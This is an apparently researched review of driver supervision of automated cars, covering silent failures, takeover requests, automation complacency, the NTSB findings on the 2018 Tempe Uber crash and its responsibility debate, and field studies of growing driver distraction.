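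Portron and colleagues suggest that limiting automated periods to between 15 and 30 minutes might be sensible. The lower figure rests on one group of 13 students, none of whom crashed. The upper figure is a guess, because they tested no periods between 15 and 45 minutes. UDV based its similar advice mainly on how tired people looked. A time limit might reduce drowsiness, but the crashes after 5 minutes are a reason to doubt that it would ensure that drivers respond.

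## What happens when the automation fails without warning?

When the automation fails silently, the driver can act only after noticing the hazard and deciding that the car will not deal with it. Someone driving manually doesn't have to make that decision, because they already know that braking is up to them.

Someone supervising a Level 2 car has watched it brake for other vehicles many times and may reasonably expect it to do so again. When it isn't going to brake, often the only sign is that it hasn't started yet. Suppose the car usually starts to brake 5 seconds before it would reach a stationary vehicle. A driver who waits one more second to be sure has 4 seconds left. A driver who always stepped in sooner would override the automation even when it was about to brake, and there would be little point in using it.

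*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes two crashes in which the automation gave no warning. In October 2022, a Level 2 car took a motorway exit by itself at 111 km/h and did not slow down for the bend. It stopped steering 2.4 seconds before hitting the guardrail and switched off completely 0.65 seconds later, with no warning. The driver reacted 0.75 seconds before the impact. Two months later, another car drove towards roadworks on a straight, lit road without warning its driver, who took over about 1.5 seconds before hitting an engineering vehicle.

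Pipkorn uses "silent failure" only for a system that stops working in a situation it was designed to handle. If the car misses an obstacle it was never designed to detect, that is a "system limitation", which the manufacturer can describe in the manual. The distinction matters for deciding who is at fault, but in both cases the driver gets no warning and has to make the same decision.

### An obstacle the car could not detect

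The first experiment in Pipkorn's thesis, reported in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), staged such a limitation on a Swedish test track. Each of the 76 participants supervised a Volvo for 30 minutes while it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. A driver hidden in the back seat simulated the automation. The researchers told participants that they had to supervise throughout and might have to intervene, for example if there was an object in the lane. Sixty learned this in detailed classroom training and the other 16 from written instructions. Participants also got a reminder if they looked away for too long or too often. Thirty had to keep their hands on the wheel, while the other 46 could take them off.

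After half an hour, participants encountered a rubbish bag or an inflatable car in their lane. They could first see it about 11 seconds before they would reach it. The car in front hid it again about 3 seconds later, then swerved aside when participants were about 3 seconds from the object. The Volvo did not brake or warn them.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers crashed, or 28%, which some accounts round up to a third.

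| Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Could take hands off | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Met the inflatable car | 8 of 30 (27%) |
| Met the rubbish bag | 13 of 46 (28%) |
| Reported high trust that the car would cope | 21 of 46 (46%) |
| Reported medium or low trust | 0 of 30 |

Holding the wheel did not prevent crashes or make drivers steer earlier. Among the 60 drivers with classroom training, those who had to hold it started steering a median of 1.31 seconds before the obstacle, compared with 1.58 seconds for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the groups were too small to rule out an effect. A 95% confidence interval for the effect on the crash rate runs from about 17 percentage points lower to 25 points higher.

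Holding the wheel may help more when the car steers the wrong way than when it fails to steer around an obstacle. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers who ignored reminders to watch the road then had to hold the wheel. This made them better at correcting the car when it drifted out of the lane without warning. A driver can feel the wheel turn the wrong way, but gets no such cue when the car heads straight for a rubbish bag.

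### Watching the obstacle and waiting

These were the same drivers as in two experiments that Trent Victor and colleagues published in 2018, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The 2018 paper examined who crashed and why, and the 2021 paper used video to time what the drivers did beforehand.

The video shows that the drivers who crashed were watching the road. All but one of the 76 participants watched it continuously for the last 2 seconds. All but one also visibly reacted to the obstacle, for example by stretching their neck to see better. Among the 60 with classroom training, the median reaction came about 7.5 seconds before they would have reached the obstacle. So most had noticed that something was wrong about 6 seconds before they began to steer, although the car in front hid the obstacle for much of that time. Of the 21 who crashed, seven never touched the wheel, ten never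 began to steer, and nobody braked.

According to Victor and colleagues, these drivers crashed because they expected the car to avoid the obstacle. In interviews after the drive, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, even though the researchers had told them it might not, and 77% said they had not realised they needed to act, or had realised too late. Most of those who avoided the obstacle had been unsure what the car would do or had not expected it to act.

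The interviews are weak evidence on their own, because drivers who had just hit a rubbish bag had a reason to say the car should have avoided it. Participants also rated their trust after the event, so the crash may have influenced their ratings. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore do not claim that high trust caused the crashes. They found that high-trust drivers began steering later, at a median of 1.10 seconds before the obstacle, compared with 1.91 seconds for low-trust drivers. But the high-trust group included everyone who crashed, and among drivers who avoided the obstacle, the two groups steered at similar times.

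An experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, which Pipkorn and colleagues also describe, provides better support. It compared drivers using adaptive cruise control with drivers using ordinary cruise control, which does not brake for the car in front. When the car in front braked and the adaptive system failed without warning, its users braked later than the drivers with ordinary cruise control. The difference in expectations came from the systems themselves, so the experiment did not rely on drivers recalling afterwards what they had believed.

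The suggested mechanism involves looming, the way an object seems to grow as it gets closer. Drivers who expect the car to brake also expect to see some looming before it does, so they need to see more than that before they conclude that something is wrong. Pipkorn and colleagues link this to predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts sensory input and responds when a prediction is wrong. Their experiment did not measure these predictions, so it cannot confirm the theory.

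High expectations can't be the whole explanation either, because 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that these drivers had been watching the car in front closely enough to notice unexpected looming, while those who crashed had been watching the scene more generally. A separate analysis of the same drives found that about 70% of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road during the preceding half hour, even though they were looking at the obstacle at the end.

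The most worrying result for Level 2 is that these drivers had been told the car might not detect an object in its lane, yet half an hour of faultless driving seems to have influenced some of them more than the instructions did.

### The same emergency with a request

Most drivers can avoid this obstacle if the car first asks them to take over. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) reports a later experiment in which drivers received a takeover request before the same event. None of them crashed, although they had been free to stop watching the road. The request also removed any doubt about who was responsible, because the drivers had switched off the automation by the time they had to avoid the obstacle. The Volvo employees who steered through the cones had the same advantage.

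*Takeover performance according to the level of disengagement during automated driving* (Gallouin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested the value of a takeover request in a simulator. Forty people each completed 16 short motorway drives, four in each of four conditions. Every drive ended in an emergency, with an average of 4.2 seconds to avoid a collision. The researchers recorded 630 takeovers.

| Before the emergency | Takeover request | Collisions |
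|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | No | 48 |
| Watching the road | Yes | 24 |
| Playing a word game on a tablet | Yes | 27 |
| Leaning back with eyes closed | Yes | 40 |

Drivers who were watching the road crashed in roughly 30% of drives when they got no request to take over, and in 15% when they got one. Without a request, they also crashed more often than drivers who were absorbed in a game but got one. In about 158 drives per condition, there were 48 collisions among drivers watching the road without a request and 40 among drivers lying back with closed eyes. This difference is small enough to be chance, so the experiment does not show that watching the road without a request is worse.

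These drivers probably had an easier task than real Level 2 drivers. The automation lasted only 2 to 4 minutes, and after a few drives they must have known that an emergency was coming. Someone who has supervised a car for months without incident has no such reason to be ready.

### Automation complacency

Drivers may also check the automation too rarely to notice a failure in time, which researchers call automation complacency. Much of the early work on it was about pilots. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Across two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulator on a PC for four 30-minute sessions.

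*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on what appears to be the first of these experiments. Twenty-four people kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel in the aircraft's tanks, while the automation monitored four gauges for faults. There were 16 faults every ten minutes. If the automation missed one, the participant had 10 seconds to notice that a pointer had moved off centre and press a key.

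For half the participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) for some of them and 9 of the 16 (56.25%) for the others. For the other half, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Participants whose automation varied were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while detection in the constant group stayed low. The difference was significant in every ten-minute block except the first. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off. The constant group then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the other group.

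The later paper *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* lists this effect of varying reliability among the benchmark findings that a theory of complacency should explain. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form a fixed view of a system that always behaves the same way and stop reconsidering it, but keep reassessing a system whose behavior varies.

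When the automation's reliability was constant, the share of failures that participants missed did not differ significantly between automation that missed two faults every ten minutes and automation that missed seven. Parasuraman and colleagues found this somewhat surprising. However, the groups were small, and even the more reliable automation failed 12 times an hour, far more often than anyone would tolerate in a car. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a driver is more likely to miss a failure that happens once a year than one that happens once a week.

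The automation had been constantly reliable for the test-track drivers, with no failures before the obstacle appeared. But the experiment had no comparison group with a less reliable car, so it cannot show that this reliability caused the crashes. Pipkorn and colleagues think drivers would probably trust a car less and steer more often if it wandered in its lane.

People can watch a reliable system well when they have nothing else to do. In the second 1993 experiment, participants whose only task was monitoring the gauges detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This suggests that complacency depends on how people divide their attention between tasks, and isn't simply an inability to keep watching. A Level 2 driver officially has only the road to watch, but a phone or a conversation may compete for their attention.

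### Can it be rational to check rarely?

People who miss a failure should not always have checked more often, so it is not always fair to call them complacent. Checking takes attention away from other things, and most checks achieve nothing if the system almost never fails. The participants in the flight simulator had instructions to focus on the joystick and the fuel, as well as to supervise the automation. Missing a fault on a gauge did them no harm, so it may have been sensible to give the gauges little attention.

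Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how much effort it takes, how likely it is to reveal a failure, and how much harm it would prevent. Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 100 hours and the driver has 5 seconds to catch it. A driver who looks at the road for one second in every five would glance at it 72,000 times, for a total of 20 hours, per mistake. That would be an absurd amount of time to spend catching a misprint, but a small amount to spend avoiding a motorway crash. If the car made one such mistake every 10,000 hours, the total would rise to 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, and some drivers might reasonably feel that was too much. However, by not looking, they would also put passengers and other road users at risk, who gain nothing from the driver's free time.

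Drivers also have little idea how often their car will fail. If dangerous mistakes happened at random, once an hour on average, the chance of seeing none in the first half hour would be about 61% (e^−0.5). Even a car that made a mistake every three or four hours on average could drive for ten hours without one. A short period without mistakes therefore cannot justify checking on the car only rarely, although it may feel like strong evidence.

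In the flight simulator, participants with varying automation caught far more faults than the others, yet did not do significantly worse at the joystick or fuel tasks. The others could probably have checked the automation more often without doing much worse at those tasks. This also makes it less likely that they missed faults because checking would have interfered too much with their other work.

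### Warnings that come too late

A car can also warn the driver too late to help. Li and colleagues tested two Level 2 cars from different manufacturers on a closed track in China, with two experienced drivers who knew what to expect. Neither car ever issued a takeover request, even when it was about to leave its lane or hit something, so the researchers treated other warnings, such as lane-departure alerts, as requests.

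Both cars held their lanes on a bend with a radius of 250 metres at 60 km/h, but drifted out at 120 km/h. One also left its lane on the same bend at 90 km/h and on a gentler bend at 120 km/h. The lane-departure warnings came 0.42 to 0.79 seconds before the cars crossed the line, with an average of about half a second. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 17 metres in half a second. The fastest of the 520 mean takeover times pooled by Zhang and colleagues was 0.69 seconds, so a driver who relied on such a warning would usually still be reacting when the car left its lane. The cars also switched off their lane-keeping functions as soon as they gave the warning.

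A car that leaves its lane does not always crash, so the driver might have a little longer before hitting a barrier or another vehicle. But a driver who waits for the alert before paying attention is hardly better off than one who gets no warning.

The cars were also unreliable at detecting stationary obstacles. At 60 km/h, neither recognised an overturned vehicle, a traffic cone or a cardboard box. One car recognised a pedestrian standing in the road and sounded a warning about 2 seconds before it would have hit them, but did not slow down. A driver who thought the warning meant the car was dealing with the problem would have made the same mistake as the drivers who watched the rubbish bag and waited.

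Li and colleagues conclude that drivers need at least 1.87 seconds' notice to take over steering and 4.12 seconds to take over braking. Both figures include 1.40 seconds, the average time left before a collision when their drivers stepped in for obstacles the cars had not recognised. For steering, the researchers added this to 0.47 seconds, the shortest warning time they report in the text. For braking, they added it to 2.72 seconds, the average takeover time from the meta-analysis. But the drivers had instructions to wait until 2 seconds or less remained if the car did nothing, so the 1.40 seconds mostly reflects that rule. It doesn't measure how long an ordinary driver would need to notice a silent failure and avoid a crash, which makes both figures less informative than they look.

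## What happened in Tempe in 2018, and what does it show?

The best-known silent failure of an automated car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo XC90 hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). The car was driving itself, using experimental automation fitted by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down until about a second before the impact.

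The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its findings are good evidence of what can happen when a person has to monitor automation without prompting, but poor evidence of how well people drive after a long automated period, though writers sometimes cite the crash for that.

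### The last six seconds

| Time before impact | The automation | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 s | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 s | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
| 2.6 s | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
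| 1.5 s | Detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Detects a bicycle in its path, recognises an emergency and withholds braking for 1 s | Looks up at about 1 s |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Disengages when the driver steers | Starts to steer left |
| 0.7 s after impact | – | Brakes |

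The car slowed from about 45 to 39 mph before the impact, but only because the automation had planned a right turn at the next junction.

The software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and whenever it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her past positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary. When it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle for long enough to build a new record, it predicted that she would continue along the next lane, as traffic normally does. It therefore tracked her for more than four seconds without predicting that she would walk into the car's path.

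Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking by more than 5 m/s² each second. In an emergency, it withheld braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to act, but the car made no sound to alert the driver when it began. After the pause, the car would brake up to its limits only if this could prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gently, without trying to soften the impact.

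Removing the pause alone would have made little difference. At the permitted rate, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Starting from 43 mph, the car would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 35 mph. Police found that with full braking the car could slow at about 9 m/s² on that road, enough to stop from 43 mph in about 21 metres, which was roughly the distance left. Uber's design left full braking to the safety driver.

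### Could an attentive safety driver have prevented the crash?

Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to Newsday (2023). The car's video, where Herzberg becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact, seems to support this, but NTSB investigators who visited the site at night found it much brighter than the video suggests. In a test four days after the crash, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The test shows that Herzberg was visible, but the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so an ordinary driver might not have noticed her from that far away.

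When the radar first detected Herzberg, the car was coming out of a long bend under a motorway bridge, where even an attentive driver might have missed her. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, when Herzberg was 243 feet (74 metres) ahead and had just entered the lane next to the car's. Stopping from 44 mph with full braking takes 2.1 seconds. The NTSB subtracted this from the time available and estimated that a driver could have waited about 1.9 seconds from the start of the straight, or 3.5 seconds from the first radar detection, before braking. It therefore concluded that an attentive person would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond.

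The estimate sets the deadline for braking slightly too early. A car braking steadily to a stop covers half the distance it would cover in the same time at constant speed, so the driver could have started braking about a second later and still stopped. The last moment to start full braking was therefore about 1.1 seconds before impact. Vasquez looked up at about that moment, but she still had to recognise the hazard and move her foot.

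However, the estimate assumes that a person supervising automation responds like someone who is driving. A supervisor must also decide that the car will not brake by itself. Uber expected its safety drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not because the software had misclassified something, and this would have encouraged them to wait. Some drivers on the Swedish test track waited too long and hit an obstacle they were watching. If Vasquez had been watching the road, she would probably, but not certainly, have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

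### What the safety driver was doing

While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. Seven of these glances lasted at least 3 seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip.

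What she was looking at is still disputed. NTSB concluded it was her personal phone, which she had placed in the console before setting off. She told investigators she had been using the tablet on which safety drivers logged events, but the tablet recorded no interaction at the time. According to Newsday, her lawyers later said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, while she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee. The answer affects how much blame she deserves, and perhaps how much Uber does, but it matters less for the human factors question because her eyes were off the road in any case.

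Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on the same stretch of road 23.5 minutes before the crash, when the car had been on public roads for only about 15 minutes. She also seems to have looked at and handled something in the console several times before the car left Uber's site. She was therefore distracted from the start, which counts against the idea that a long period of automation gradually wore down her attention.

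### The alert she answered

Vasquez had responded promptly to an alert earlier in the same trip. According to the tablet's data, the system warned her 19 minutes and 25 seconds before the crash that the automation was disengaging. She took control 3 seconds later, logged the event, and switched the automation back on after about 10 seconds.

Three seconds is close to the average takeover time in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled. About four minutes earlier, Vasquez had looked away from the road for 26.5 seconds. The crash tested only her unprompted monitoring, because no usable request came before it. In the same car on the same evening, she could respond normally to a request and yet fail to notice a pedestrian without one.

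The comparison is suggestive but not controlled. NTSB does not report where Vasquez was looking when the earlier alert sounded, whether anything dangerous was happening, how well she then drove, or what kind of alert it was. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the system gave an early warning before disengagements it could predict, such as at the edge of the mapped area. If a sensor failed, it sounded the alert and handed back control at the same moment. A 3-second response would be unremarkable after an early warning, but after a sensor failure the car could have travelled about 60 metres at 45 mph before she took control.

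If Vasquez had again needed 3 seconds, an alert at the first radar detection, 5.6 seconds before impact, would have left her 2.6 seconds, enough to stop. An alert when the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, would have been far too late. The actual alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, so Uber could not have solved this simply by programming it to sound the alert sooner. An alert for every object detected beside the road would have sounded almost constantly, and safety drivers would have learned to ignore it. A takeover request can cover only the hazards that the system recognises, which is why Uber employed someone to watch for the others.

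### The safeguards Uber had removed

Uber knew that its software would make mistakes, since the tests were meant to find them. The NTSB therefore examined what else could have prevented a mistake from killing someone. It found that Uber had removed or neglected several safeguards, which left Vasquez as almost the only protection.

Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, while the other logged unusual events on a laptop. About five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to the person at the wheel. The company said a new tablet had made logging simple enough for one person, and that the change allowed it to run more cars. Vasquez, who had started her training as an event logger, switched to working alone in October 2017. Drivers working alone occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet. A second person might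 also have spotted Herzberg, or discouraged Vasquez from watching a television show.

Uber required safety drivers to hold their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, and it banned phones. A camera filmed each driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. The Tempe site had 16 supervisors for 254 safety drivers. Even with so few checks, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a car. The number of violations was probably higher, since Uber found no violation by Vasquez before the crash and had given her a performance award.

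Uber also expected a lot of its safety drivers, whose task was to watch for the automated system's rare mistakes. They could spend up to 10 hours driving, with a compulsory break only after 4.5 hours. Vasquez had been at the wheel for just 45 minutes, so long hours do not explain her behaviour that night.

The car also had Volvo's emergency braking system, which Uber's automation switched off whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The system sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and began to brake 1.4 seconds before impact. The car avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

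These results may slightly overstate the system's performance. Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The system could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian only at speeds up to 43 mph, about the speed the car was going. But Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and an ordinary XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Volvo's braking would therefore probably have saved Herzberg's life, whether or not Vasquez had looked up.

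After the crash, Uber solved the radar problem by changing the frequency of its own radars, and kept Volvo's system on during tests. It also restored the second person, removed the one-second pause and changed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This shows that the faults were fixable, although software revised after a crash should be expected to pass a test based on that crash.

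### What the crash is evidence of

The crash has become a standard example partly because it was the first in which an automated test vehicle killed a pedestrian, partly because there is second-by-second data on it, and partly because one identifiable person had the job of preventing it. Writers on many other kinds of automation also use it. For example, *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) applies it to military teams of people and AI, and *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) places it beside the Chernobyl disaster and the loss of an Air France airliner.

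Some of these discussions confuse watching the road, which was Vasquez's job, with reacting to the alert. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), which describes a class on the crash, asks whether anyone can react with 0.2 seconds' notice. Nobody can, but Uber did not expect Vasquez to wait for the alert, and Herzberg had been in view for several seconds. The primer also asks whether someone can hold their hands and feet over the controls for hours while a car drives itself, which is a better criticism because it concerns the task Uber set.

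The division of roles between Vasquez and the car was also unusual. The NTSB says the automation was intended to be Level 4, because it was supposed to handle the whole route without help. Houck, in *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, calls it Level 3, but a Level 3 driver may look away until the car signals them to take over, and Uber's rules required constant attention. Vasquez therefore had roughly the duties of a Level 2 driver in a car that steered, turned and stopped at traffic lights on its own. Monitoring such a car is probably harder than monitoring an ordinary Level 2 car, because the person has less to do and sees the car handle more.

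Vasquez was also a paid supervisor with at least three weeks of training, which included practice with dummies that stepped into the road. If a trained employee could fail this badly, private drivers with no training might do so too. But few private drivers would spend whole evenings repeating the same 11-mile loop. We can't tell from this crash alone which group would monitor better.

The crash provides even less evidence about the effects of a long automated period. The 19 minutes of automation often mentioned in reports are counted only from when Vasquez switched it back on. The car had been on public roads for 39 minutes, and the known interruption to automation lasted about 10 seconds. By either measure, her distraction began near the start. There is also no shorter automated period or manual drive by the same person for comparison.

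The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue either. Vasquez could have slept for 7 hours the night before and for more than 12 on an earlier night that week. This doesn't rule out passive fatigue, since nobody measured her alertness during the drive. But a simpler explanation for why she was looking down is that she was watching a television show.

The crash also cannot be used to judge takeover quality, because Vasquez began to steer only 0.02 seconds before impact, too late to change the outcome. We do not know whether she would have braked smoothly or swerved too hard with another three seconds. For the same reason, the crash is not evidence of lost skill. The NTSB ruled out her driving experience and her knowledge of the system as factors.

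The crash shows that a person can fail to monitor automation for long stretches without anyone noticing, and that a silent failure can then be fatal. It is harder to show that the automation caused the inattention. The NTSB calls Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, notes in a statement added to the report that she had completed the same route successfully 73 times. Complacency is a plausible explanation and fits the experiments on reliable automation. But people also look at phones while driving ordinary cars, and some safety drivers may simply have disliked a dull job. Without knowing how Vasquez behaved when she drove manually, we can't tell how much the automation contributed.

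Her 73 trips would have been a poor reason to trust the car. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash. If a fatal mistake happened once every 50,000 trips on average, a safety driver would have a 99.9% chance of completing 73 trips without one. One crash is too few to estimate the rate, but a car that failed that often would be far too dangerous to leave unwatched.

The case is well known because someone died. Uber caught 18 other safety drivers who had looked at their phones without causing a death. A single crash can show that this kind of failure is possible, but not how often people monitor badly or how often bad monitoring leads to harm. Estimating those rates would require footage of many drivers, including those on uneventful trips. Uber was collecting such footage but reviewed very little of it.

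### Who was responsible?

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of safety drivers and lack of measures against complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. They also included Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly while impaired by methamphetamine, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB's purpose is to prevent accidents, and under its rules, a finding of probable cause does not assign blame or legal liability.

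Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, which had settled with Herzberg's family, but in 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday reports that the prosecutor told the court she had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by putting her in the car without a second employee.

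The case ended without a trial, and no criminal court compared the safety driver's share of the responsibility with Uber's. The decision not to prosecute Uber does not establish that the company did nothing wrong. Some later accounts misreport this outcome. *Bad, mad, and cooked*, published the year before the driver's plea, states that a judge had held her solely liable. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* states that the courts found her fully at fault and exonerated Uber.

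The most influential criticism of blaming the safety driver comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argues that control of an automated system is spread among designers, managers, regulators and the person at the controls, but when something goes wrong, the public and the law tend to blame the nearest person, even if that person had little control over what happened. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone because they absorb blame and so protect the technology and its reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

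Elish developed the idea from older accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the instrument the operators relied on misled them. News coverage still focused on human error. Elish saw the same pattern in Tempe, where the police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault but left open the possibility of charges against the safety driver. She also questioned whether the safety driver's role was reasonable, since researchers had known for decades that people are bad at stepping in at the last moment.

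She wrote before the NTSB published its final report, which strengthens her case in some ways by showing how rarely Uber had checked its cameras and how many other safety drivers had used phones. A company that knows people often fail at a task, and still relies on one person to do it perfectly, shares responsibility when that person fails. But the report also weakens the claim that the operator takes the blame while the technology appears faultless, because much of the report concerns faults in Uber's software and management.

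But Vasquez had much more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. She had a clear view through the windscreen, working brakes and a few seconds to use them. The car's design did not require her to look away for a third of the journey, and she knew that Uber banned phones. If a moral crumple zone is someone who takes the blame for events they could barely influence, Vasquez does not fit the description well. Elish accepts that the concept does not apply to every automated system. Her example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose faulty software gave patients massive overdoses. The manufacturer got the blame rather than the technicians.

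Two later works fall between these views. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) accepts that Vasquez acted negligently, but objects that she alone carried criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures. *What's my role?* (2024) also considers her blameworthy for failing to monitor the car, but argues that the failures of others had increased the burden on her. This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence. Responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided up, so neither Uber's failures nor Vasquez's choice to watch a television show excuses the other. Elish's argument works better as an objection to blaming only Vasquez than as a defence of what she did.

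Punishing a safety driver may deter others from using phones, but it does not make it easier to watch a road for hours while nothing happens. The University of York's *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where does responsibility lie?* recommends reviewing any arrangement that makes someone responsible while they are only monitoring. Where possible, designers should automate the monitoring or give the person effective prompts. In Tempe, a prompt that depended on the software recognising Herzberg would have come too late, but an eye-tracking system could have alerted Vasquez much earlier, when she first looked away for more than a few seconds.

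## What changes over weeks and months of use on real roads?

The safety driver in Tempe had completed the same loop 73 times before the crash, and those uneventful trips may have made her less watchful. One crash cannot show whether this happens to drivers in general, so researchers have lent cars to ordinary drivers and filmed them for weeks. They mostly record a change of habit. A driver who looks away more each week will be less ready to take over when needed, even if they have lost no skill.

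### A month with a Volvo

The best-known figures come from a study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After a month with Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020). The study had 20 volunteers, according to ETSC's *US study shows drivers let their focus slip* (2020), but only ten of them drove the Volvo.

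*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed data from those ten drivers and added two more groups, for a total of 29 drivers. Each person borrowed a Volvo S90 for four weeks around Boston and used the automation as they liked. Analysts watched the video for distractions that occupy the hands and usually the eyes, such as handling a phone, using the car's screen, eating or grooming. They counted only driving above 25 mph on motorways and similar roads.

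| Group and mode | Distracted, weeks 1–2 | Distracted, weeks 3–4 | Both hands off, weeks 1–2 | Both hands off, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, manual | 12.1% | 16.8% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| A, Pilot Assist | 5.7% | 18.8% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| B, manual | 12.8% | 9.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| B, Pilot Assist | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| C, manual | 15.2% | 18.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| C, Pilot Assist | 31.8% | 33.7% | 1.5% | 2.0% |

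Drivers in groups A and B (ten people each) seem to have been cautious with the automation at first. In the first two weeks they spent less time distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, and in the last two weeks they spent more. From the beginning, the nine drivers in group C were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist.

The increases in groups A and B are based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, group A used Pilot Assist for 1.0 hour in total and group B for 0.6 hours. Group A's 6.2% of time with both hands off the wheel was less than four minutes, and group B's 24.7% of time distracted was about nine. One or two people could have produced either figure. Group A's odds of driving with both hands off in those weeks were 17 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving, but with so little data the 95% confidence interval runs from 3 to 88.

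Group C used Pilot Assist for about 26 hours over the month, so its figures are more reliable. But its members also drove more than twice as much as either other group, and their training had stressed the automation's benefits, while groups A and B had heard more about its limits. Either difference might explain why group C relaxed so early. Volvo also updated the software twice during the study, so each group drove a different version. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, Reagan says he could not tell whether the software was responsible. His main conclusion was that all three groups were more distracted with the technology.

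The study shows how repeated short use may change a driver's habits. It does not cover long automated periods, since the average trip included only 13 minutes on the roads the researchers analysed.

### Learning how long the car will wait

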